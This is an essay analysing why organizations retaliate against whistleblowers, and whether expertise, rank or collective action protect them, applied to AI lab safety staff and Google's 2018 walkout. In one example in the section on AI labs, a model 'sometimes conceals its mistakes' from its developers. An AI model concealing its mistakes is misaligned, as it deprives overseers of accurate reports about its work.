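People also retaliate when they have little to gain. In *Why good guys finish last*, Sumanth, Mayer and Kay (2011) proposed psychological explanations besides power and dependence. One is moral disengagement, in which people find reasons not to feel guilty about something they would normally think wrong. The production manager may tell himself that the engineer brought her troubles on herself by going behind his back. Moral emotions, such as anger at someone who seems disloyal, can also drive him. Sumanth and colleagues also draw on system justification theory, which holds that people are motivated to see existing arrangements as fair. A complaint can threaten a person's view of himself, his group or the whole system. Even a colleague who gains nothing from the skipped tests may therefore resent the engineer for suggesting that he works for a dangerous company.

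Their article developed a theory without testing it, but some of the other evidence fits. The Ohio State study suggested that managers may be more likely to punish anonymous whistleblowers, whom Miceli said they might see as cowardly traitors. Anonymity doesn't make the company more dependent on the wrongdoing. In the Kate and Kevin experiment, only the person raising the objections differed. Forbes' *Female Whistleblowers Face More Retaliation* (2022) reports that slightly reframing the objection can reduce retaliation against both men and women. Framing shouldn't matter much if people react only to what they stand to lose.

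Personality may matter too. The DEOMI fact sheet cites research in which agreeable and forgiving people were less likely to retaliate, though the research covers retaliation in general, not only against whistleblowers. So two managers who depend equally on the same practice might treat the same engineer quite differently.

Researchers could test dependence against self-justification by checking whether retaliation continues after a company fixes the problem. If the company retaliated to protect the practice, it has much less reason to continue once the practice has ended, unless it wants to deter others. An angry or embarrassed manager may hold a grudge for years, especially if the fix proved him wrong. The Ohio State study found more retaliation when complaints went unresolved, which is mild evidence for dependence. But people whose complaints went unresolved may also be more inclined to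 see later setbacks as retaliation.

Kate Kenny, one of the researchers who interviewed whistleblowers about their treatment, makes a more basic criticism, that power should not be treated as a resource a person holds. Emerson similarly wrote in 1962 that power is a property of a relationship, and that calling someone powerful is empty without specifying over whom. A senior engineer may be able to overrule a junior designer but have no power over the finance director whose figures she is questioning. A survey that measures her power by her rank will miss this difference.

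Power can also change during a dispute. The company may need the engineer's cooperation while it prepares for an inspection, but not once the inspectors have her documents. People of the same rank may not receive the same deference, which could help explain why the results at the base differed for men and women.

### What dependence predicts at an AI lab

Applying the theory to a frontier AI lab requires inference, since the evidence above comes from quite different workplaces. A lab earns money by selling access to its models. Its standing with customers, investors and recruits depends partly on having one of the best models, and a model loses much of that advantage when a competitor releases a better one. Training and releasing models quickly is therefore a core practice with few substitutes.

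The theory predicts that safety staff will meet the most resistance when they ask the lab to delay or cancel a training run or a release, and less when their request fits the existing schedule. For example, a researcher who finds that a new model sometimes conceals its mistakes could recommend adding a monitoring tool that will be ready before the launch, or keeping the model out of use until someone understands the cause. The danger is the same either way, but only the second recommendation threatens the release date. If managers treated her much worse for making it, that would be better evidence for the dependence theory than any correlation between retaliation and the seriousness of the problem.

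A lab's dependence on speed changes over time. A three-week delay might do little harm when no competitor is close to a release, but a great deal just before a rival's launch or during a funding round. The same warning could therefore be received better at one time than at another. Near and Miceli cite a finding that organizations are more likely to break the law when the resources they need are scarce, which suggests that a lab short of money would be harder to slow down. If all labs had to run the same safety test, a lab could no longer get ahead by skipping it, and a researcher who insisted on it would be asking her employer to give up much less.

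A lab may also depend on governments and customers believing that it is careful. This could help a researcher who warns her managers in private, because an accident would damage the lab's reputation, but hurt her if she gives the same warning in public. The theory gives some reason to expect a lab to treat external reporting more harshly than internal reporting, beyond any difference that reverse causation would produce.

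AI labs need to keep their technical methods from competitors, so they have a reason to react strongly to any unauthorized disclosure, whether or not it concerns safety. Dependence could therefore explain either a sincere attempt to protect trade secrets or an attempt to silence a critic, but it can't show which happened in a particular case, such as OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak and two other safety researchers in October 2026.

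If retaliation comes from self-justification, we would expect some different patterns. Many people at a lab may believe that it is more responsible than its competitors and that the world is safer if it stays ahead. They could take criticism of its safety work as an attack on their reason for working there, even when the lab could easily act on it. In that case, a researcher who complains about a misleading sentence in a safety report might fare as badly as one who asks for a month's delay.

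To find out whether a lab retaliates more when a concern would cause a longer delay, an investigator would need a list of the concerns staff had raised and an estimate of the delay each would have caused. Someone who didn't know how the lab had treated the staff should make the estimates. The investigator could then compare the estimates with later changes in each person's pay, computing quota and access to models. A single lab might not have enough cases in a year to show a clear pattern.

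## Are scarce experts protected?

Scarcity probably makes an expert harder to fire, but there is little evidence that it protects her from milder retaliation. In experiments, high-ranking people meet less hostility when they object to something unethical, at least if they are men. But one of the earliest studies of whistleblowers found more retaliation against employees their organizations valued.

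### The case for protection

Near and Miceli expected organizations to retaliate less against an engineer who alone understands a boiler's control system, partly because she could leave and take that knowledge with her. They also thought she would be more credible, so leaders might fix the problem rather than risk the public taking her side.

That threat works only if another firm would hire her, which is unlikely if nobody else uses the same control system. Job offers alone wouldn't protect her much either, because a company can easily lose someone it can replace in a week. A general shortage of engineers would make her hard to replace and also make it easy for her to find another job, which may be why people often treat the two as the same thing.

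Near and Miceli expected large organizations to retaliate more, because they can more easily reassign the work of someone who leaves. If they are right, an AI lab that grows from 200 employees to several thousand will lose one reason to tolerate its critics.

Scarce experts may also be more willing to resist unfair treatment. Near and Miceli cite a laboratory study in which participants played employees treated unfairly by their employer. Those who learned that their position was critical to the organization were more likely to resist, however unfair the treatment was. But this held only for less legitimate tactics, such as working slowly, and these participants also had other advantages. If experts speak up more often, they could suffer more reprisals in total even if each complaint carried less risk.

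### Idiosyncrasy credit

Colleagues may also tolerate more from someone they value. The psychologist Hollander (1958), in *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit*, used the term "idiosyncrasy credit" for how far a member can depart from the group's expectations before the group punishes her. She earns credit by being good at the group's main activity, or through other qualities such as charm or high standing elsewhere. She loses credit when she deviates, and if she runs out, the group stops regarding her as a member.

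An engineer who has spent five years fixing her colleagues' drawings can therefore complain about the pressure tests and lose little credit, while a new hire who says the same thing in his first week might use up all of his. Hollander also suggested that a high-status member loses less credit than a marginal one for the same deviation.

But a person has a separate balance of credit with each group she belongs to. A safety researcher might have plenty of credit with other researchers and almost none with the executives who decide when to release a model. Hollander expected groups with a definite task to care more about competence at that task than about other qualities. If executives see the lab's task as releasing models, they may give more credit to someone who can make a training run work than to someone whose papers outsiders admire.

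Hollander thought that leaders can break rules that bind ordinary members but lose credit quickly if they disappoint the expectations attached to their own role. Their standing also suffers if the group doubts that they sincerely want to belong. An expert with an attractive offer from a rival can leave more easily, but colleagues who know about the offer may doubt her loyalty and have less patience with her criticism.

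### Why a valued insider may be in more danger

A company can dismiss a junior clerk's warning about unsafe boilers by saying he doesn't understand them, but it is harder to say that about the engineer who designed the controls. She also knows which records an inspector should ask for and which of the company's excuses are false. If the company intends to keep skipping the pressure test, it therefore has more reason to attack her credibility or cut off her access to information.

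Near and Miceli expected the expert's credibility to make leaders listen to her. That is plausible if the company could easily resume the tests, but if it can't, her credibility mainly makes her more dangerous to the company as a witness.

Parmerlee and colleagues surveyed people who had filed employment discrimination complaints. Organizations were more likely to retaliate against complainants whom they valued for their age, experience or education, and against those whose cases lacked public support. This is evidence against the idea that valued employees are safe from retaliation.

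But age, experience and education don't show whether someone is hard to replace. An engineer with 25 years' experience may have unique knowledge, or she may do a job that a younger colleague could do for half her salary. Her employer might respect her experience and still prefer the younger colleague.

Data from formal complaints also have a selection problem, because a company may quietly settle with most of its valued employees before they file. Those who do file would then mostly be people whose employers had decided to fight. Senior employees also have more to lose, so they may have more retaliation to report. A manager can take an important project away from an experienced engineer but not from a trainee who never had one.

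### Does rank help?

There is better evidence on rank. Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016), in *When are Do-Gooders Treated Badly*, ran three experiments on moral objection, which means opposing a morally questionable practice or refusing to take part in it:

- In the first, working people recalled an occasion when they had let a coworker's questionable behavior pass. They then described another coworker who either had or hadn't objected to it.
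- The second was an online hiring task with racist and sexist undertones, in which someone refused to comply.
- In the third, a virtual teammate refused to complete a business case because of concerns about child labor.

Objecting made people seem less warm, but the effect was smaller for those with formal authority. Participants were also less inclined to insult, pressure or be unfriendly to a high-ranking objector than to a low-ranking one. In the third experiment, this difference appeared in participants' behavior as well as their stated intentions.

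Wellman and colleagues' explanation is that people expect a boss to take a stand and a junior employee to follow instructions. The same objection therefore looks like leadership when it comes from a boss and like a disruptive personal agenda when it comes from a junior employee. These expectations have little to do with how much the organization needs the person objecting. If they are right, being irreplaceable might not protect a junior researcher, while rank could protect a manager who is easy to replace.

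Women seem to get less of this protection, as the survey of the military base suggested. The experiment with objections from "Kate" and "Kevin" is one of four studies by the management researchers Kundro and Rothbard. Another used archival data with a sample of 33,715. Kundro and Rothbard found that power helped female objectors less than male ones because people saw the women as having less self-control. Rothbard's business school goes further, saying that power doesn't protect women from backlash (Wharton, 2023). In their own summary, the researchers claim only that women benefit less, so women could still benefit a little.

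### People whose job is to report problems

If people punish objections mainly for being unexpected, they should be more tolerant of objections from auditors, inspectors and safety staff, whose job is to raise them. A production manager may be annoyed when an inspector stops the line, but he has little reason to suspect her of a private grudge. This is only an inference, because Wellman and colleagues tested rank rather than job duties.

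Near and Miceli's example of a Defense Department auditor who alleged an involuntary transfer shows that employees with a formal duty to report can still claim retaliation. A single allegation can't show how common such treatment is.

The role may also protect only some kinds of reporting. Managers at an AI lab might expect a safety researcher to find problems, write them up and accept their decision about the release. If she asks the board to overturn that decision, the managers may think she has exceeded her role, even if she considers it part of her job. Her colleagues may also discount her warnings because they expect her to raise concerns. A warning from an engineer who normally pushes for faster launches could get more attention, even if he knows less about the danger.

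### Bosses who resent talent

A talented employee can attract hostility before she has criticized anyone. *Fall from Grace* (Kakkar, Sivanathan and Gobel) cites research in which dominant leaders tended to ostracize or demote talented members of their group and withhold critical information from them. These leaders also kept talented subordinates from bonding with others, to protect their own position. So a company may badly want to keep an expert whose manager would prefer that she leave.

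An employer who wants to dismiss an expert will usually accuse her of something, so it matters whether people judge high-status offenders more harshly. Kakkar and colleagues review conflicting evidence:

- Winners of a "CEO of the Year" award lost more pay after poor results than other chief executives did.
- In a study of British members of parliament, those of high status faced more severe consequences than others for the same alleged offense. The case was the 2009 expenses scandal, according to Social Science Space's *It's Dangerous To Be An Elite* (2013).
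- Other experiments, and a study of court sentencing, found that high status led to more lenient treatment.

Kakkar and colleagues suggest that whether status protects someone depends on how they gained it. People can gain status through dominance, by being assertive and controlling, or through prestige, when colleagues admire their knowledge and their willingness to share it. The researchers expected observers to punish dominant people more than prestigious people when an offense could have been an honest mistake.

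The researchers first looked at minor penalties given to 756 ice hockey players over two seasons. Among high-status players, those with more prestige got fewer penalties, while dominant ones got more. But the measures of prestige and dominance were indirect. They measured prestige as the part of a player's salary that his performance and several other factors couldn't explain, and dominance by combining salary with the width of his face relative to its height.

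A laboratory study was a better test of cause and effect. An actor led 38 small groups, acting either controlling or helpful. The 152 participants then learned that he had apparently kept almost all the money he was supposed to share, although a computer might have made the decision. When they chose four puzzles for him to solve for money, they picked an average of 1.86 hard ones if he had been controlling, compared with 1.60 if he had been helpful. In an online experiment, 491 people read about an executive accused of underpaying tax or of racial discrimination. They recommended much harsher punishment when the executive was dominant but not respected by colleagues than when he was respected but not dominant, a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations.

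These experiments concern alleged misconduct rather than whistleblowing, but the two can overlap. If a lab accuses a researcher of mishandling confidential information, her colleagues may have to decide whether it was an honest mistake. They will probably be kinder to someone who has helped them for years than to an equally brilliant colleague who bullied them. But Kakkar and colleagues suspect that prestige could backfire when the offense contradicts what the person is admired for. A researcher known for being trustworthy might suffer more from an accusation of leaking. Unlike an executive deciding what to do about a critic, the participants also had no warning to suppress or launch date to protect.

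### Three kinds of value

An employee can be valuable because the product depends on her work, because her presence reassures customers and regulators, or because other employers want to hire her. A capabilities engineer, who works on making a lab's models more powerful, may have the same outside offer as a safety researcher but be in a much stronger position. The numbers below are invented.

| | Capabilities engineer | Safety researcher |
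|---|---|---|
| Outside offer, per year | $3 million | $3 million |
| Value of her work to the lab's product | $20 million | $2 million |
| Chance that her departure causes a scandal | 2% | 20% |
| Cost of a scandal | $50 million | $50 million |
| Expected cost of losing her | $21 million | $12 million |
| Cost of sidelining her if she stays | $20 million | $2 million |

The expected cost of dismissing an employee is the value of her work plus the cost of a scandal multiplied by its probability. For the safety researcher, that is $2 million plus 20% of $50 million, or $12 million. Dismissing her is cheaper than dismissing the engineer, but still expensive.

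A lab that takes the engineer off important work loses most of what it was paying her for, but it can sideline the safety researcher with little harm to the product, and outsiders may not notice as long as her name is still on the website. In this example, the lab loses ten times as much by sidelining the engineer. A researcher valued mainly for what she adds to the lab's reputation is therefore much better protected from public dismissal than from being sidelined, which surveys suggest is the more common penalty.

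The comparison could easily go the other way. A launch may depend on a test that only the safety researcher can run, or her work may make the model more useful to customers. A lab seeking government contracts might have far more to lose from a scandal. But the table leaves out any benefit managers expect from silencing her. An executive who thinks her warnings are delaying a profitable launch may see her departure as a gain.

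### What an outside offer doesn't protect

The market for AI researchers was very strong by 2025. In June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, disputed how widespread such offers were, and Altman had an obvious interest in how his staff saw a rival's recruiting. Either way, these were offers to a small elite at the height of a hiring contest, so they are weak evidence of a typical safety researcher's options. Safety specialists can find work at rivals too, as Jan Leike did when he joined Anthropic soon after leaving OpenAI in 2024. But demand for AI researchers didn't stop OpenAI from dismissing three safety researchers in October 2026, whatever its reasons.

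A researcher who has spent a year studying how one lab's unreleased models behave can replace her salary by taking another job, but she will lose access to those models. At a university she may have to work with weaker models, and at a rival lab she will have to start again with different ones. If her concern is about a specific model, she may no longer be able to investigate it after she leaves.

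If she resigns, she also gives up her influence over the lab's decisions. A better-paid job elsewhere doesn't help if she wants the lab to delay a dangerous release. Her managers may realize this and expect her to put up with a lot before she resigns. Near and Miceli expected employees with acceptable alternatives to blow the whistle more often, but that assumes employees mainly fear losing their income.

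Equity can also make it expensive for her to leave the lab. Suppose she has $4 million in shares that vest in equal monthly amounts over four years. If she leaves after 18 months, she keeps $1.5 million and loses $2.5 million. A new employer might compensate her for the loss, but perhaps less generously if she has already been fired, because she can't threaten to stay at the lab. Even her vested shares may be hard to sell while the lab is private, because she may have to wait for it to arrange or approve a sale.

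Foreign researchers face a further risk. Someone working in the United States on an H-1B, a common visa for skilled workers, normally has at most 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. Several labs may want to hire her, but one has to complete the paperwork in time. An offer she arranged before speaking up is therefore much more useful than a general belief that somebody would hire her.

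Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a bad reputation with a few executives can close off much of the job market. A rival may welcome a researcher who criticized a competitor's carelessness, especially if it thinks its own practices are better, but it may be less keen to hire someone who says every lab is moving too fast. An accusation of leaking could hurt a researcher's chances even more, because a rival has its own secrets to protect and may not be able to find out whether the accusation was fair.

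## Does speaking as a group help or hurt?

A concern signed by forty people is harder to ignore than one signed by a single person, and few companies could easily dismiss forty people over a letter. But this may not protect whoever organized the letter. Researchers have rarely compared how managers react to joint and individual concerns. The best figures on reprisals after collective action come from American union campaigns. The unions' organizers reported that employers dismissed workers in about a third of these campaigns.

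### Why numbers could work either way

When the boiler engineer complained alone about the skipped pressure tests, her manager could tell himself that she had misread a record or held a grudge. Seven engineers, including her, signed her letter to the head of engineering. They are unlikely to have all made the same mistake if some of the others checked the records themselves. If the other six relied on her account, their signatures mostly show that they trust her.

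A company also depends more on a group of employees than on any one of them. It may be able to replace one engineer within a month, but losing seven at once could stop production.

On the other hand, the seven had to coordinate before they wrote, and the head of engineering may wonder what else they are planning. He could take a private remark as an attempt to help, but a joint letter looks more like a demand. It also has an audience, which makes managers worry more about their image. Somebody must have drafted the letter and asked the others to sign, so the company can probably identify the organizer from its email records.

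Black, Newton and Nahrgang (2025), in *From an Uncoordinated Cacophony to a Coordinated Harmony*, expect speaking as a group to both help and hurt. They distinguish coordinated collective voice from several employees making the same point separately. In their theory, coordination makes an organization more effective but also splits it into factions, and the balance depends partly on how centralized the organization is and whether the group brings warnings or proposals. They describe existing research as divided between organizational behavior scholars, who mostly study individuals, and industrial relations scholars, who study unions.

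### How managers react to joint and individual concerns

Two sets of experiments directly compared speaking up as a group with speaking up alone, and their results conflict. *Research on the Influence Mechanism of Team Voice on Team Leader Voice-taking* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports the result more favorable to groups. In its first study, 179 participants judged suggestions from a whole team and from one employee. They considered the team's suggestions more legitimate (more proper within the organization), and this judgment was more strongly linked to acting on the suggestion. Because the same people judged both cases, some may have guessed what the researchers were comparing.

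Fan and Li then surveyed 99 team leaders in three waves and ran further experiments with 350 people. Leaders who considered team voice legitimate were more likely to act on it, or pass it upward, if they thought their own boss was open to ideas. So even if the engineers convince their manager, he might not act on their concern or pass it on because he expects the director to be angry with him for raising it.

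The other comparison found almost no difference. Cheung and Liu, in *How Should We Speak*, randomly assigned 99 undergraduates to read about an employee who raised a point either for himself or for "he and several fellow staff members". Speaking for others did not significantly change how much participants liked him or how they rated his performance, a measure that included whether they would recommend him for promotion. In a scenario about bus routes, participants were slightly less willing to endorse the group's idea (5.43 against 5.62 on a seven-point scale), but the difference wasn't significant by the usual standard.

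This is weak evidence that numbers don't matter. With about 50 people in each group, the ratings had to differ by roughly 0.4 standard deviations to reach significance, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Only one employee spoke in either version, which is very different from forty people signing a letter. For one scenario, the paper reports the same average for liking and performance ratings, which is probably a copying error.

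Support from even one colleague may help the person who spoke first. Mendoza School of Business describes an experiment in which 1,188 people read a transcript of a sales meeting. When one employee publicly repeated a colleague's idea and gave her credit, both gained status in the readers' eyes. But the idea was a response to falling sales, and readers might have reacted differently if the two employees had been pointing out the boss's mistake, or if the readers had been the boss.

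These studies suggest that a group may get a somewhat better hearing than one person. None of them measured dismissal or marginalization, so they don't show whether the group's members will be safer afterwards.

### Talking to coworkers first

Employees usually have to talk to each other before they can raise a concern together, and researchers know more about those conversations. In *Voice Flows to and around Leaders*, Detert, Burris and colleagues (2013) asked 117 managers and professionals to describe occasions when they had spoken up. Where the order of conversations was clear, 46% of the concerns they took to their boss had gone to someone else first, usually a coworker. For concerns they took to a manager outside their chain of command, the figure was 70%. People used these earlier conversations to check whether they were right, gather evidence and decide how to present the concern.

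A second study covered 801 employees and their managers in 93 units of North American credit unions. Units performed better when employees spoke up more to the unit's leader, and worse when they spoke up more to coworkers with little power to change anything. But badly run units also give people more to complain about, so this is not clear evidence against organizing. Also, much of the talk between coworkers in the first study concerned small matters, such as a colleague who overreacted in meetings. Only 27% of what people told coworkers was about improving the whole unit, compared with 76% of what they told their boss.

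A later paper, INFORMS's *Speaking Up and Getting Results* (2023), also found that the listener matters. Speaking to bosses with the authority and resources to act was associated with a 12–15% increase in implemented ideas and later sales performance, while speaking to peers was associated with a 10% decrease. The boiler engineers did both when they discussed the problem among themselves and then wrote to someone who could restart the tests. A group that only complains in a private chat channel takes some of the same risk of discovery with much less chance of changing anything.

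### Activists inside companies

Management scholars use the term "issue selling" for attempts to get senior managers to pay attention to a problem. *Selling Issues to Top Management* (1993), by Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford, treats whether to work alone or with others as one of the seller's choices. A coalition brings more knowledge and contacts, but its members have to agree on what to ask for, which may mean dropping the demand that the most worried member cares about most.

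Maureen Scully and Amy Segal's *Passion with an Umbrella* (2002) examines employees who organized for change within their own workplace on issues such as race and gender. Such activists know how the company makes decisions and can appeal to its stated values, but they also rely on it for their salaries. Forrest Briscoe and Sean Safford's *The Nixon-in-China Effect* (2008) traces how large American companies came to offer benefits to employees' same-sex partners. When companies known for resisting activists adopted the benefits, other companies became more likely to follow.

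Katherine Kellogg's *Operating Room* (2009) bears more directly on protection. She observed two hospitals that were supposed to cut the very long working weeks of trainee surgeons. Senior surgeons opposed the change at both, and reformers succeeded at only one. Reformers of different ranks at that hospital could meet away from these opponents, build trust and agree on how to act. This suggests that a group is stronger if its members can talk before their opponents find out, although other differences between the two hospitals might explain the result.

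These studies mostly explain how activists win and offer much less evidence on how often employers punish them. In *Social Activism in and Around Organizations* (2016), a review of this research, Briscoe and Abhinav Gupta argue that insiders know more about their target than outside activists do but also depend on it more. That fits Emerson's theory of power, but it doesn't establish whether an employee who depends on the company is safer with allies.

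### What happens to people who file grievances

A grievance is a formal complaint under an employer's dispute procedure, often alleging that the employer has broken its union contract. It usually concerns one employee's treatment, so it isn't collective voice in the strict sense. But in a unionized workplace, the employee has an organized group behind her and a written procedure to follow, which ought to make retaliation harder.

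Lewin and Peterson (1999), in *Behavioral Outcomes of Grievance Activity*, followed employees of four unionized organizations over two three-year periods. Employees who filed grievances didn't differ significantly from their colleagues in performance ratings, attendance, promotion or turnover before or during the grievances. After the settlement, their ratings, attendance and promotion rates fell relative to their colleagues', and more of them left.

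The timing makes it unlikely that the people who filed grievances were worse employees all along. Lewin and Peterson conclude that employers seem to punish people who file, but they can't rule out that the employees' work really got worse. The fall in attendance could support either explanation. A resentful manager can mark down an employee's performance more easily than he can invent absences, but she might be staying home because he is making her miserable or because losing the grievance has left her disillusioned with the job.

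An experiment by Olson (1992), *Voicing discontent*, gives some support to the second possibility. Olson randomly gave some of 157 participants a reason for a dispute with their manager, and gave some a procedure for complaining. Those with a reason for a dispute performed worse on objective measures. Olson concludes that at least part of the apparent punishment in earlier field studies may reflect a real decline in performance. However, a grievance can both harm performance and provoke retaliation.

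Lewin and Peterson found a similar pattern among the supervisors of employees who filed. If the employer was punishing those supervisors too, they had a personal reason to discourage complaints, even if senior managers welcomed them. The boiler engineer's manager may therefore resent a joint letter partly because his own boss will ask why seven of his staff are unhappy.

More complaints don't always lead to a measurable backlash. *The limits of using grievance procedures to combat workplace discrimination* examines what happened after the US Postal Service moved its complaint form mostly online in November 2018. Complaints with at least one sex-based allegation rose by about 40%, mainly in places with good broadband. The gaps between men and women in turnover, hiring and promotion stayed the same. The Postal Service doesn't seem to have punished women as a group for the extra complaints.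 It could still have punished individual complainants without this showing in the data, because a few hundred damaged careers would hardly change the averages in such a large workforce.

### Dismissals during union campaigns

In a union campaign, employees speak up as a group on a much larger scale, and the employer can often identify the organizers. For *No Holds Barred*, Bronfenbrenner (2009) randomly sampled 1,004 American union elections held from 1999 to 2003 in workplaces with at least 50 eligible voters, and surveyed the lead union organizers of 562 of them. The organizers reported that employers dismissed workers in 34% of campaigns, threatened to close the workplace in 57% and threatened to cut pay and benefits in 47%.

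Organizers are not neutral observers, and a lost campaign may seem more brutal to the person who ran it. Bronfenbrenner responds that official decisions, campaign documents and newspaper reports have repeatedly confirmed what organizers told her, and that employers would be unlikely to admit illegal acts in a survey. She also obtained the records of the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that runs these elections and investigates violations.

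*Unlawful* (2019), published by the Economic Policy Institute, the same think tank that published Bronfenbrenner's paper, counted formal charges from elections in 2016 and 2017. About 42% of elections involved a charge that the employer had broken the law, and about 20% involved a charge of illegal dismissal. Bronfenbrenner's 34% came from organizers' reports, and many unions never file a charge, so the lower figure doesn't show that dismissals became rarer after her study.

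| What the researchers counted | Rate | Percentage of what |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissals reported by organizers, 1999–2003 | 34% | Campaigns surveyed |
| Any charge against the employer, 1999–2003 | 40% | Elections |
| A charge of illegal dismissal, 2016–17 | 20% | Elections |
| Settlement, or a ruling for the union, 1999–2003 | 45% | Charges |
| Charge withdrawn before the NLRB issued a complaint, 1999–2003 | 26% | Charges |
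| Charge found to have no merit, 1999–2003 | 23% | Charges |

A charge is an allegation, and even the 45% isn't a count of proven violations, because an employer may settle a weak case to avoid legal fees. A withdrawn charge doesn't show that the employer did nothing wrong. Multiplying the 40% by the 45% doesn't give the share of campaigns in which employers broke the law, because one campaign can produce many charges. According to Bronfenbrenner, unions often don't file charges because doing so could delay an election they expect to win, because workers fear further retaliation, or because they doubt they will get a remedy.

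The 34% is a share of campaigns, so it doesn't mean that a third of union supporters lost their jobs. Suppose that 100 campaigns each involve 100 workers, and that the employer dismisses two people in 34 of them. The average worker's risk of dismissal is about 0.7%. But if each campaign has five leading organizers and everyone dismissed is one of them, an organizer's risk is almost 14%. Collective action can therefore be dangerous for its leaders even when it is fairly safe for most people who join.

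An employer also has reasons to fight a union that don't apply to a letter about safety. A union can raise wages and limit managers' authority for decades. Agreeing to a letter's request to delay one model costs a lab much less, although the delay could still be very expensive.

### Why an employer might punish only the organizers

Suppose 40 employees sign a letter, two of whom organized it. The employer thinks that deterring future protests is worth 5 units, and replacing anyone who leaves costs 1 unit. These numbers are invented too. Dismissing all 40 would cost 40 units, so the employer won't do it. Dismissing the two organizers costs 2 units plus the cost of replacing anyone who resigns in response. If each of the other 38 has a probability $p$ of resigning, the expected cost is

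$$2 + 38p$$

If each remaining member has a 5% chance of resigning in response, the employer loses 3.9 units and still comes out ahead by dismissing the organizers. At 10%, it loses 5.8 units and does better to leave them alone. The two choices are equal at about 8%. The employer's decision therefore depends on how many resignations it expects, and a large group can protect its organizers even if most members would never resign over them.

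A longer list of names doesn't necessarily make the organizers safer, and 40 committed colleagues would protect them better than 100 lukewarm ones. If the organizers collect 100 signatures by softening the letter until nobody minds signing it, each signatory may care less about what happens to them. If each of the other 98 has a 2% chance of resigning, the employer's expected loss from dismissing the organizers is just under 4 units, which is low enough to make dismissing them worthwhile again.

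The employer also has to guess how many people would leave. If managers expect 2% of the 38 to resign but 20% do, the dismissals cost 9.6 units and everyone ends up worse off. The signatories could try to prevent this by announcing that they will resign if anyone is punished, but managers may not believe a threat that is so easy to make. If the organizers have scarce skills and each would cost 3 units to replace, dismissing both would cost more than the deterrence is worth even if nobody else left.

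The calculation assumes that punishment deters people, which is plausible. *Speaking Up in Groups*, by Morrison, Wheeler-Smith and Kamdar, studied 42 groups of engineers at a chemical company in India. Engineers spoke up more in groups whose members shared a belief that doing so was safe and effective, even after the researchers accounted for each engineer's own satisfaction and attachment to the group. The researchers suggest that one memorable event, such as a colleague being reprimanded for speaking up, can shape these beliefs. Kyle Brykman, a management researcher quoted in Smith School of Business' *How Leaders Can Help Teams Find Their Voice*, says his study found that employees learn from seeing a manager shut a colleague down. But a dismissal might also anger people who had barely noticed the letter, and could then encourage more people to speak up than it deters.

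The calculation changes again if the employer marginalizes the organizers instead of dismissing them. It could take both off their main projects for perhaps half a unit each, and few colleagues will resign because someone else has lost interesting work. A group that could prevent a dismissal may therefore fail to prevent marginalization, which is more common.

Organizers are also more likely than other signatories to have broken a rule, for instance by using a company mailing list or sharing a confidential document to persuade people. That gives the employer a reason to dismiss only them, which may be genuine or a pretext. Companies and employees disagreed about which it was after several protests at technology companies since 2018.

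### When does American law protect a group?

The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees in the United States, with or without a union, when they engage in "concerted activity", which roughly means acting together over pay or working conditions. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court sided with seven machinists whose company had fired them for walking out of a bitterly cold workshop. The law can also protect an employee acting alone if she speaks for her colleagues or is trying to get them to act together, so it can cover an organizer before anyone else has joined.

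The Act excludes supervisors, who are defined by their authority rather than their title. Someone who uses her own judgment to hire, dismiss, discipline or assign work to others will usually count as one. A safety researcher who leads a team might therefore have no protection for signing the same letter as the people she manages. In experiments, formal authority reduced hostility towards people who objected to something unethical, but under American labor law it can leave them with less protection.

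The Act also might not cover a protest about a product's risks to the public. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), the NLRB ruled against two nurses who had called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home, because it considered the call to be about the residents' welfare rather than the nurses' working conditions. The Supreme Court took a similarly narrow view in *Jefferson Standard* (1953). During a contract dispute, television technicians handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of their station's programs without mentioning the dispute, and the Court allowed the station to fire them for disloyalty.

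Whether the law protects a letter from AI safety staff may depend on whether it concerns their working conditions or only the public. A complaint that staff have to work through the night because management has halved the time for testing is about working conditions, while a warning that the model could help someone build a weapon is about the public, even if the same people sign both for the same reason. A letter that says both has a better claim to protection than one that mentions only the weapon, but the signatories may not know whether they are protected until a case is over. The NLRB's majority also changes with the presidency, and its reading of the law often changes too.

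Even a clear violation may lead to only a small penalty for the employer. In the cases Bronfenbrenner examined, the worst financial penalty was back pay, which averaged a few thousand dollars per employee, and employers could delay the most serious cases by three to five years. Back pay would be higher for a well-paid AI researcher, but if she were reinstated after four years, the lab would long since have released the model she wanted to delay.

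## What did technology companies do to protest organizers after 2018?

Since 2018, thousands of technology workers have signed petitions or walked out without any reported punishment, while several organizers lost their jobs or said that managers had sidelined them. Google was an exception in 2024, when it responded to sit-ins by dismissing far more people than the police had arrested. Some companies granted part of what protesters wanted and also got rid of organizers, occasionally within the same month. The companies usually said they were enforcing rules on data or conduct. No court or labor board has made a final decision in any of these cases on whether that was the real reason.

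### Google's 2018 walkout

In October 2018, the New York Times reported that Google had paid Andy Rubin, the creator of its Android software, $90 million when he left after an accusation of sexual misconduct, which he denies. Employees organized a walkout a week later. They wanted Google to stop forcing harassment and discrimination claims into private arbitration and to put an employee representative on its parent company's board. About 20,000 people in 50 offices took part.

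Google met some of the protesters' demands within a week. In a memo reproduced in Quartz's *Read Google CEO Sundar Pichai’s full memo outlining updated sexual-harassment policies*, it made arbitration optional for individual claims of sexual harassment or assault and let employees bring a colleague to interviews with HR. It didn't guarantee the same changes for temporary staff and contractors, who made up nearly half of the workforce. *Read Google CEO’s response to employee sexual harassment protests* (D’Onfro, 2018) reported that the company also refused the board seat. In February 2019, Google dropped forced arbitration for all employee disputes.

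Pichai had expressed support for the walkout, and there were no reports that Google disciplined participants in large numbers. But in April 2019, two organizers, Claire Stapleton and Meredith Whittaker, told colleagues in an open letter that the company had retaliated against them (Kowitt, 2019, *Employees Accuse Google of Retaliating Against Them for Their Organizing Efforts*). Stapleton, a marketing manager at YouTube, wrote that two months after the walkout she learned she would be demoted and lose half the people reporting to her. She said that when she complained to HR, her manager started ignoring her and gave her work to other people, and she was told to take medical leave although she wasn't ill. By her account, Google investigated and reversed the demotion only after her lawyer contacted the company.

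Whittaker, who worked on AI ethics, wrote that to stay at Google she would have to abandon that work and give up her role at an outside research institute she had co-founded. She dated this to April 2019, just after Google disbanded an AI ethics council because employees objected to one of its members. So even if Google was punishing her, the walkout may not have been the main reason.

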